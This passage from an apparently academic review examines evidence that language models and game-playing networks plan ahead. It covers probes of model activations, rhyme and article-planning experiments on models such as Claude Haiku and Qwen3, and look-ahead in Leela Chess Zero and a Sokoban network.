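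It is harder to dismiss the worry that the probes detect only features of the prompt. A difficult maths problem takes more steps, and the model is more likely to get it wrong, so a probe that detected only difficulty could predict both the number of steps and whether the answer is correct. Similarly, one of the multiple-choice questions asks where someone who wants to be around people might go. The right answer is "populated areas", and a probe that detected the right answer would nearly always predict the model's answer too. Comparing the probes with guessing doesn't rule any of this out. A better control would be to train a probe on a different model's activations for the same prompts. If it predicted the first model's answers just as well, it would presumably be detecting features of the prompts.

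The choice of animal is the most convincing of the six because the prompt leaves it open. For example, one story begins with a big car named Dependable, and the model added a parrot.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for choice of animal and for correctness at successive points during the answer. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They take this to mean that the model starts with an overview, then writes token by token, and finally has written enough to make the outcome clear. But they had trained these probes on activations from the prompt. The information may have stayed in the activations throughout but been encoded differently in the middle of the answer, making the probes less accurate there.

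In another test, Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their answers before giving them. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the true lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did far better than either. The researchers conclude that the models encode more about their coming answers than they can explicitly access. If they're right, length is like Elga and Rayo's phone book case, where information is available for one purpose but not for another. But the activations might represent how broad the question is rather than the length of the answer, and the probe might have learned from its labelled examples to convert breadth into a number of tokens.

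### Paragraphs and false starts

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to reconstruct the whole next paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at the blank line between two paragraphs. They decoded the activations in two ways. In the first, they transplanted them into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt and had it generate text. In the second, they used a text autoencoder, a separate network that compresses a passage into a list of numbers and can expand the list back into text. They trained a linear map from the activations to the autoencoder's numbers for the coming paragraph.

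They then measured how similar the results were to the real paragraph, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The transplant averaged 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. Writing from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and letting the model write the paragraph again with all the earlier text in view scored 0.82. Giving the model only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, so the activations at the blank line helped about as much as five tokens of text.

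The reconstructions captured the subject more often than the details. With the linear map, 76 percent were at least in a related general area, but only 3 percent shared details with some supporting facts. The transplant matched the subject less often (43 percent) but the details more often (15 percent). Of the whole-document outlines decoded from the end of the prompt, 54 percent matched the subject at least moderately, and only 24 percent shared even minimal details.

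In a different model, Gemma-2-9B, they looked for the point at which the next topic appears in the activations. They used pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and transplanted activations from each token near the break. Over 20 pairs, the similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at the blank line and 0.65 after it. While the model was finishing one paragraph, its activations apparently held little about the next. This is only moderate evidence that the model doesn't plan far ahead since, as Pochinkov and colleagues point out, a method that finds no plan may have failed to decode one that was there.

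Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, found that the range over which activations predict later output isn't fixed. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B repeatedly guess the heights of random adults in the UK, and collected 69 sequences of 60 guesses from each model, each with a different starting number. They then used regressions to predict later guesses from the activations at earlier tokens. Overall, R², the share of the variation in the guesses that the regression accounts for, fell steeply as they looked further ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that information about later tokens can fade quickly or persist, depending on the task.

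But when Yan and colleagues fixed the distance at eight tokens, about three guesses ahead, the model's output could be predicted much better from late activations than from early ones. R² started low and rose over the sequence to nearly 0.8 in Llama and almost 1 in Qwen.

They explain the rise with a Bayesian model. Given a prompt I, the probability of a whole response s is

$$P(s \mid I) \propto P(I \mid s)\,P(s)$$

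The last term is the model's prior, its general leaning towards some responses. A human-written prompt differs from the text the model produces, so on this account it leaves the model uncertain about which response fits, and the prior has more influence. As the model writes, more of the text in its context is its own, so its uncertainty shrinks and its plan settles. On this view, the early plan was real, but the model later abandons it.

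A second experiment gives this account partial support. Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more, then repeated the request with the model's own 64 numbers in place of the originals. If a model processes its own text with less uncertainty, its first new number should be less biased the second time. Where the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original numbers and 9.4 after its own. But where the true mean was −30, the average moved slightly further away, from −31.8 to −34.3. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was statistically significant.

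### Preparation and by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for why activations carry information about later text, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something it doesn't need for the next token, because it will help with a later one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the same information happens to help later.

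Training can produce either. It adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, the sum of the model's errors at every position in a text. The model uses the same weights at every position, but we can treat their use at position i as a separate set, θᵢ. The adjustment then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

where ℓⱼ is the loss at position j. The terms with j = i reward computations that help with the prediction at hand. Those with j > i reward computations at position i that reduce errors later on, and they are what encourages pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained models without the j > i terms, which they call myopic training, and compared them with models trained in the usual way. If pre-caching matters, the myopic models should do worse.

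They first built a task that demands pre-caching. At each position n, a small network receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 0 or 1, and must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

With the switch off, the network only has to repeat xₙ. With the switch on, it has to add up the sines of the previous ten inputs, which is much easier if it has computed each sine in advance. The sine of the current input never helps with the current answer, but networks with ordinary training computed it anyway, and a linear probe could find it after the first layer. When the switch was on 30 percent of the time, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

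On real text, by contrast, myopic training did almost as well as ordinary training. A small GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. The myopic model therefore got about 94 percent of the benefit of seeing earlier text without any training to prepare for later text. Preparing for later text also did little to worsen the ordinary model's next-token predictions. When Wu and colleagues trained another model to use the ordinary model's stored activations for the past and focus on the next token, its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

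In small models, then, most of the useful information about later text seems to be breadcrumbs. But across models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training worsened predictions more as size increased, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger models plan ahead in a way that small ones can't. All but one of the models that Dong and colleagues probed were larger still, so pre-caching may account for more of what their probes detect.

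A network can pre-cache information without representing an option. The stored sines are ingredients for an answer, and the network prepares them without choosing between answers. A breadcrumb could still represent a coming output, since a model about to write a paragraph on Mayan architecture might need to represent that topic just to choose the first word. The comparison shows what kind of training pressure put the information there, but not what the information represents or whether it determines what the model writes.

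### A model that counts by twos

Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, because the current number determines them all. But the model needs no plan, because it only has to add two each time and can do that without representing any number beyond the next.

The height experiment may be open to this objection. Yan and colleagues asked for independent guesses to keep one from depending on another, but they also had the model always take its most probable token. A model running in that way can fall into a repeating pattern. If the later guesses did so, the activations at one guess would predict the guess three places on almost perfectly, and R² would rise towards 1 with no plan at all. (Overfitting is a further risk, with 69 sequences and more than 3,500 numbers in each set of activations, but it wouldn't by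 itself explain why R² rises.)

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the information Dong and colleagues decoded affects the answer. They took pairs of story prompts that led the model to introduce different animals. While the model was continuing the first story, they replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with those from the second. If the decoded state determines the animal, the first story should then get the second story's animal. This happened less than 10 percent of the time in every model they tested. In most cases the original animal still appeared.

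They add that the text before the animal is named is generic. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many other animals are small and curious, so the model could have written everything up to "fox" without having chosen an animal.

This is strong evidence against the simplest reading of the animal probe, that the state at the end of the prompt is the model's decision. It is weaker evidence that no decision exists, because the swap changed only one token's activations and the model could still use what it had computed for the rest of the first story's opening sentence. A choice of animal stored there, or in several places, would survive the swap. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features settle the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them. They also found that the swap worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the other models they tested. Llama-3-8B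 was the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had used.

Dong and colleagues accept that more work is needed to establish whether and how these representations influence the answer. So far, their probes and the paragraph decoders support only the claim that, before a model writes an answer or a paragraph, its activations carry information about what it is going to write, more about the general subject than about the details. In the one case where someone has checked whether the model relies on the decoded state, it mostly didn't.

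### One option and no outcome

Even if better interventions found a state that determines what the model writes, that state would represent only the option the model takes. Dong and colleagues label each prompt with a single answer, so their probes can't detect a second answer that the model nearly gave. They suggest training probes on the range of answers a model gives when sampled repeatedly, which would come closer to representing a set of options, but they leave this to future work.

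The labels also cover only the model's text, such as how long the answer is, which animal is in it or what the next paragraph is about, and not what a reader does with it. In the almond cake example, we might learn from a probe trained on such labels, before the first word, that the model is going to warn the user. But the probe could give the same reading whether the model expected the user to heed the warning or defy it.

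## Plans that shape the words leading up to them

Swapping the activations at the end of a story prompt rarely changed which animal the model introduced, and the words before the animal would have suited many other animals. Better evidence of planning would come from changing a model's representation of a later word and finding that the earlier words change to suit it. A model plans forward when its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word, and backward when the representation also causes it to produce earlier words that prepare for the later one. Since 2025 several groups have run experiments of this kind, mostly on rhyming couplets, because the end of the first line restricts how the second can end. All of them found some signs of planning, but they disagree about which models plan and how far ahead.

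### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could manage both by choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues instead expected the model to improvise, writing whatever seemed likely and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

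Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to the features that produced it, using a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that stands in for part of the network and approximates its computation with features that people can often interpret. This gave them a graph of which active features raised which others. The graph describes the stand-in and may misdescribe Haiku, so they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing features in Haiku itself.

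According to the graph, the "it" at the end of the first line activates features for words that rhyme with "it". These activate features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features are active at the line break, before Haiku has written any of the second line, and they later promote "rabbit" as the last word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features or injected others at the line break, the probabilities of the possible last words changed as predicted. They also turned "rabbit" and "habit" down and a feature for "green" up at each of the other tokens in turn, but this had no effect.

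So far this is forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers traced the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the comparison disappeared. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes the new line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the ending had changed too, from "like a starving", which leads up to an animal, to "a powerful", which leads up to a habit.

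They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and in 70 percent of cases Haiku ended the line with the injected word. Without an injection, Haiku followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both lines, the earlier words lead up to the injected one. But in a poem about a bot named Claude, Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to "green". The 70 percent figure is based only on last words, so it is a measure of forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from the individual lines.

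Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and call their cases existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacked the right features or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Across everything they studied, from poems to medical questions, the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

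### Two definitions of planning

To look for planning in other models, researchers needed a definition they could apply to any text. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans if it represents a later word or concept and that representation has two effects. It must cause the model to produce the word more than one token later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to write something beforehand that the word fits (backward planning). In their example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the representation meets the condition for forward planning. But the model can predict the "is" in between without knowing the capital, so the representation probably plays no part in producing "is", and there is no backward planning.

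Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, give a definition that a program can largely check. Let yₙ be the next token and yₘ a token further on. Each feature f in layer l has a direction W_l[f], which is the vector it adds to the activations when it is active. The feature has *future-token encoding* for yₘ if translating this direction straight into scores for the whole vocabulary puts yₘ among the top few tokens. To test for *precursor influence*, the researchers subtract some multiple of the direction from the activations h at an earlier position t,

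$$h_{l,t} \;\rightarrow\; h_{l,t} - \alpha\, W_l[f]$$

and let the model write the rest again. The feature passes if yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ no longer appears. A model is planning when a single feature has both properties. If a feature encodes the later token but matters only immediately before it, the model is improvising. They leave a case undecided when the later token already appears in the prompt or when the intervention reduces the output to nonsense.

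These definitions cover different cases. Nainani and colleagues require the words in between to change, but they don't require the new words to suit the planned word. An intervention that merely led the model to write a different continuation could therefore meet their definition. As written, their definition also excludes Hanna and Ameisen's standard case, in which a model writes "an" because it is about to write "accountant", since no token lies between the two words.

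Nainani and colleagues tried the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature met both criteria at any point in the line. One group of features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it" and another to compulsion ("had to grab"). The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. So the model produced a roughly sensible rhyme without planning it.

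The researchers also took 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified the model's behavior as planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the rest unclassified. In one exercise, the model has to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. It starts by calling `digits.sort()`, and a feature for "sort" is active before it writes "digits". When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. This looks like a short plan in which the model writes "digits" to prepare for "sort".

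Another of their examples is hard to accept as a plan. The task is to compute a tetrahedral number using a formula that contains (n + 2), and Nainani and colleagues trace a plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the prompt. Judging by its position, 18 tokens in, this is the "find" in "Write a function to find", which comes before any mention of tetrahedral numbers. Activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token, so they couldn't contain a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature did push the model towards a wrong, recursive solution, so the feature passed both tests. Nainani and colleagues admit that for some features that pass, only one of the top ten tokens is related to the task. The true number of planned solutions may therefore be lower than 13.

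### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen studied the shortest-range case of backward planning, in which a planned word affects the word just before it. Each prompt gives one example and then describes a word for the model to supply, as in "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", the model must already represent "accountant". The prompts cover 458 professions and objects, 105 of which need "an". They tested five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

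All five models wrote "a" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it. The two smallest never wrote "an". The 4B model sometimes did, the 8B model did so more often, and only the 14B model wrote it in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the small models usually named the right thing, so they didn't fail simply because they couldn't think of the words.

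The researchers next looked for features of the planned word that were active at the final "is" of the prompt. When a model had correctly written "an", they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. When it had wrongly written "a", they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default. Multiplying randomly chosen features by five didn't help.

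This might still happen without planning if the direction for "accountant" resembled the direction for "an", so that raising one raised the other. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output. Zeroing the features now did much less harm, and multiplying them made things worse as often as better. Most of the original effect must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an".

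Another objection is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word, which would make the article the start of the answer rather than preparation for it. Hanna and Ameisen reply with a task that makes this less plausible, in which the verb has to agree with a number the model has not yet written. They also tried Spanish articles and Chinese measure words (similar to "loaf" in "a loaf of bread").

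| Early word | Example | Later word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there… | 1 | "Is" correct every time from 8B upwards; changing the features for the number changed the verb |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es… | pulpo (octopus) | "La" correct less than 60 percent of the time at every size; few planning features, and changing them did little |
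| Chinese measure word | In the pond there swam four… | fish | Swapping features between ten sentences produced the expected measure word in 20 to 52 percent of cases, generally more often in larger models |

The mechanism evidently extends beyond English articles, but it didn't carry over to Spanish, even though the Spanish task has the same form as the English one. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen3 is less capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

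### Longer range

Hanna and Ameisen had the largest Qwen3 model they used write 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics, then asked each model to write the second lines. The 14B model produced exact rhymes about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent counting lines that matched only in their vowels. Its features suggest that when it starts the second line, it represents little about how the line will end. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching end make the model attend to the end of the first line. The rhyme features there activate similar features in the second line, which lead the model to produce a rhyming word.

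They then turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from a couplet with another rhyme. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, so there was some forward planning. To look for backward planning, the researchers cut the last word off lines written with and without this intervention, and had the models finish both kinds while still pushing them towards the new rhyme. If the lines written with the intervention had been leading up to that rhyme, they should have been easier to finish with it. The intervention had changed the words of the lines, in the larger models more than random sampling does, but the changed lines were no easier to finish with the new rhyme than the original ones. Nainani and colleagues' criterion doesn't distinguish this kind of change from preparation.

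In the larger models, features for a specific coming word did become active during some couplets, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen used features like this to steer the models as they continued the openings of 100 children's stories. In one story, steering changed what a girl did from "saw a cat and started to follow it" to "saw a cat in the night". The 14B model did best, but only about 10 percent of its continuations contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the text before the word to fit it.

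They conclude that Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan several tokens ahead, and they suggest two reasons. Backward planning is hard to learn because each kind of later word needs its own kind of preparation, and training on existing text does little to reward it. A model that fails to predict "an" is penalized slightly on that token, but the training text then supplies the "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. A model trained by reinforcement on text it has written itself would have to continue from its own mistakes, and might learn to plan more. These are conjectures, and since 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, the low rates are weak evidence about the largest models.

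### Planning in small models

Maar and colleagues attribute planning to models more readily. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and describe implicit planning as a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters up.

Their intervention doesn't need a transcoder. They collected first lines from ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and averaged each model's activations over 85 lines from each family. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed

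$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

and added *s* to the activations at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the models that rhymed worst to begin with, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the unsteered model produced the original one.

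To test for backward planning, the researchers take a second line out of its poem, remove the last word and have the model fill it in. Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with. If it still tends to supply a word from the rhyme family the line was written for, the rest of the line must lead to that rhyme. This happened more often than chance in every model, and nearly as often for lines steered toward new rhymes.

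They also asked questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the question mark shifted the answers, and in all 23 models the articles shifted with them.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where language models store a planned rhyme. They studied fourteen models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes usually predict ordinary text at the same distance. The information was generally more clearly concentrated at the line break in larger models.

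Then they tested whether the models use the rhyme information at the line break. They replaced the activations there with those from a poem with a different rhyme, for example one whose first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright". In Gemma-3-27B, 67 percent of the new lines took the other poem's rhyme. In each of the thirteen other models, at most 7 percent did. The same replacement at the rhyme word itself worked in nearly all the models, with success rates of 76 percent in Qwen3-32B and 75 percent in Llama-3.1-70B. Throughout the new line, these two models get the rhyme from "fright" and make little use of the copy at the line break.

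In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30 of 62. Five attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, account for almost all of the effect. But Ma and Rui used only five pairs of poems, and the success rate at the best single layer ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. A check with steering vectors on many more poems agreed with these results.

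### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended, not whether the earlier words prepared for that ending, so they didn't test backward planning. A model that attends to "fright" throughout the second line could choose every word to lead to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, so the two groups agree on the one model that stands out in Ma and Rui's data.

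Successful steering at the rhyme word is also weak evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues found that it usually worked best in the lower layers, where the activations still mainly represent the word itself. Changing them there is much like changing the last word of the poem's first line. A model that improvised, attending to the first line only when it needed a rhyme, would also switch to the new rhyme.

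So their case depends on the earlier words, where their methods could overestimate planning. Lines that end in "night" or "light" tend to be about darkness or brightness. A second line on the same subject might well end in "light" without any plan, and it would still pass the test of being finished out of context. The steering vectors are averages over whole lines, so they could carry these themes too. Maar and colleagues rebalanced rhyme families in which too many lines ended in the same word, but this only partly helps. In the question task, nearly every question that calls for "eye" also calls for "an", so a vector made from such questions could promote "an" directly. Maar and colleagues report no control like the one Hanna and Ameisen used to measure this direct effect.

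Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test could err in the other direction. They kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it finished the lines, and a strong push might hide small differences in how well the lines led up to that rhyme. Their rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so they may have changed only part of the plan. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement.

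How far ahead a model prepares also matters. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the planned rhyme into the second line, where they mostly affected the words towards the end. In one example, steering changed "every trick" to "sun and rain". The new phrase, much like "in the night" in Hanna and Ameisen's stories, is chosen to end in a certain sound. If most planning in open models is of this kind, small models can plan but seldom plan a whole line.

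The studies also differ in what they count as the target of a plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, and Nainani and colleagues require a feature for the exact token, but Maar and colleagues count a plan for any word that ends in the right sound. A small model could easily represent the sound from the start without representing a particular word, which would count as planning under Maar and colleagues' definition but as improvising under Nainani and colleagues'.

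The best-supported view is that several open models with about 4 billion parameters or more prepare for a word one or a few tokens ahead. The strongest evidence for longer plans comes from some poems written by Claude Haiku. In models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, the evidence for them depends on measurements that have other plausible explanations.

Training may matter as well as size, but the findings on it are also mixed. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than their base models. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It sometimes failed because it was planning towards a wrong answer. But Hanna and Ameisen found that base models were slightly better at "an" and clearly worse at "is", and they attributed this to how closely each kind of training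 resembles each task.

### Whether "an" is a means to "accountant"

Backward planning partly resembles means–end reasoning. The model writes "an" because it represents "accountant", and it would have written "a" if it had represented "therapist". To say that the model writes "an" in order to get to "accountant", we would need "an" to make "accountant" more likely and the model to represent that it does.

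Hanna and Ameisen made the models continue from both the right and the wrong article and checked whether the intended word followed. The larger models produced it more than 80 percent of the time after the right article, but the best of them did so only 30 to 40 percent of the time after the wrong one. So for these models, the outcome contrast between writing "an" and writing "a" is at least 0.4 when the outcome is that "accountant" comes next.

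The results for "is" and "are" were different. After the wrong verb, the 14B model often wrote a different number, but the smaller models almost always wrote the correct one, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The 8B model seems to have been one of these, although it always wrote "is" when "is" was correct. If so, its "is" agreed with the coming "1" but did not make "1" any more likely, so it was not a means to "1". This still counts as backward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because the earlier word fits the later one.

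Even where the early word affects what follows, nobody has shown that the model represents this effect. The known mechanism runs from a feature for "accountant", through features for saying "a" or "an", to the word "an". Training could build such a link because "an" comes before words like "accountant" in ordinary text. Nothing identified in the mechanism represents how likely "accountant" would be after "an" or after "a". The control for direct effects shows that the link has intermediate steps, but not that any of them represents the effect of choosing "an".

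The evidence so far also suggests that the models learned separate habits. We might expect a general grasp of how earlier words affect later ones to show up in more than one task. But when Hanna and Ameisen used features from the article task to steer models that were writing stories, the planned word often appeared, though seldom with an article in front of it. They also found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that rhymes and answers to questions depend on different attention heads.

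Haiku's couplets are harder to dismiss in this way, because no rule of grammar requires "like a starving" before "rabbit". With "rabbit" injected in another poem, Haiku led up to the word differently, which is more flexible than repeating a stored pair of words. But a feature for "rabbit" could also promote the language that usually appears near the word, such as mentions of hunger or whiteness, and comparisons. The line would then lead up to "rabbit" without Haiku having any representation of what makes those words lead there.

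People don't think about consequences when they say "an accountant" either, so we wouldn't normally credit them with a means–end belief about the article. We would if they adjusted the article when its effect changed. The experiments so far have changed the end, from "rabbit" to "green" or from one rhyme to another, and found that the earlier words changed too. To find out whether a model represents how the end depends on the earlier words, researchers would have to keep the end fixed and change which words lead to it.

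The end in all these experiments is also a piece of the model's own text. If a model did represent "an" as a way of getting to "accountant", the belief-relative account would at most let us say that the model wants the word "accountant" to appear. Even that assumes the model intends the planned word and doesn't merely predict it.

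## Representing alternatives and what would follow from each

The experiments on rhymes and articles looked for one later word that the model was going to write. An outcome contrast also involves what would follow from an option the model doesn't take. A model that warns the user about the almonds in the cake would also have to represent the option of saying nothing, and predict that the user would then be more likely to eat the cake.

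One strongly encoded plan can't show that a model represents alternatives and what would follow from each. A model trained to warn everyone who mentions an allergy might strongly represent the warning, and even the user putting down the fork, without representing what would happen if it gave no warning. Even representing two options and two outcomes wouldn't be enough unless the network also represented which outcome goes with which option.

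A report that a network "considers alternatives" could mean three different things. The network could have a list of likely continuations. Every language model outputs such a list, and Claude Haiku seems to hold a short one internally when "rabbit" and "habit" are both active at a line break. Or the network could have a plan with a fallback, so that another plan takes over when the first one fails. It might work out the second plan only at that point and never represent the two together. Finally, the network could make an evaluated comparison, attaching a result to each option and choosing by those results. To show this, a researcher has to change the result attached to one option and see whether the network's preference changes. Only an evaluated comparison is an outcome contrast that guides choice, and the best candidates for it come from networks that play games.

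### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, the same general type of network as a language model, and it treats the 64 squares of the board much as a language model treats tokens. It processes a position once and gives a probability to each legal move. Even without search, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

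Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The first move gives away a knight, so it makes sense only because of the third. (They count each player's turn as a move.)

For each puzzle they also made a slightly altered board, with a change that affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and swapped in activations from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, swapping them at the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and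 the one where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

The researchers also traced how the third move affects the first. One attention head often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the one number that controls this transfer to zero, out of about 1.5 million like it, lowered the log odds of the top move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, which should prevent Leela from using information about what the rook would do there. The log odds of the top move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A probe given the first move's landing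 square identified the third move's with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for a network with random weights.

These results are stronger evidence of look-ahead than the couplets. A feature for "rabbit" could promote words that usually appear near rabbits, but Leela gives up the knight partly because of a rook move two moves later. Still, the results all concern only the best line of play. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles with one winning line that Leela finds, and they note that they didn't test whether Leela compares lines.

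In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on puzzles where the same network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3. Each move also had to lead to a reply and a third move that the network predicted with fairly high probability. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles met all the conditions. Cruz replaced the activations at the square where the third move of one line would land with those from an altered board. This often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. The effect was smaller than in the single-line puzzles and varied between types of puzzle, some of which had only a few dozen examples.

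Since the probabilities of all the moves add up to one, lowering the probability of one move raises the probability of the others. Leela could therefore be scoring each move on its own, without weighing one line against another. The attention head from the earlier study does seem to process each line separately. This would still be enough for an outcome contrast, because an agent that calculates two expected utilities separately and picks the higher one is comparing them.

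A more serious doubt is whether Leela represents the third move as something the first would lead to. It might instead have learned to associate certain arrangements of squares with certain good first moves, and Cruz accepts that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The piece-movement heads are some evidence against pattern matching, because they suggest that Leela works out what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached. So on these few hundred puzzles, Leela probably makes something close to an evaluated comparison.

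Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where Leela loses the correct move, to find out whether look-ahead breaks down there or still runs and is overridden. The answer, according to its subtitle, is that "Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead". If that is right, an interpreter who decoded Leela's look-ahead perfectly but assumed that Leela always acts on it would still misread some of its choices.

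### Rival routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Three studies examine a small network called a DRC, which runs through its three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It learned the game through reinforcement learning, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and a small penalty for every step. It was not given a simulator for trying out moves.

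Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes on the activations at each square. One probe predicts the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, and another predicts the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. The predictions, drawn on the board, trace routes from boxes to targets. Similar probes trained on the board instead of the activations did far worse, so the probes weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves.

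To test whether the network follows these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. The player took the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random directions of similar size succeeded at most 34 percent of the time on average.

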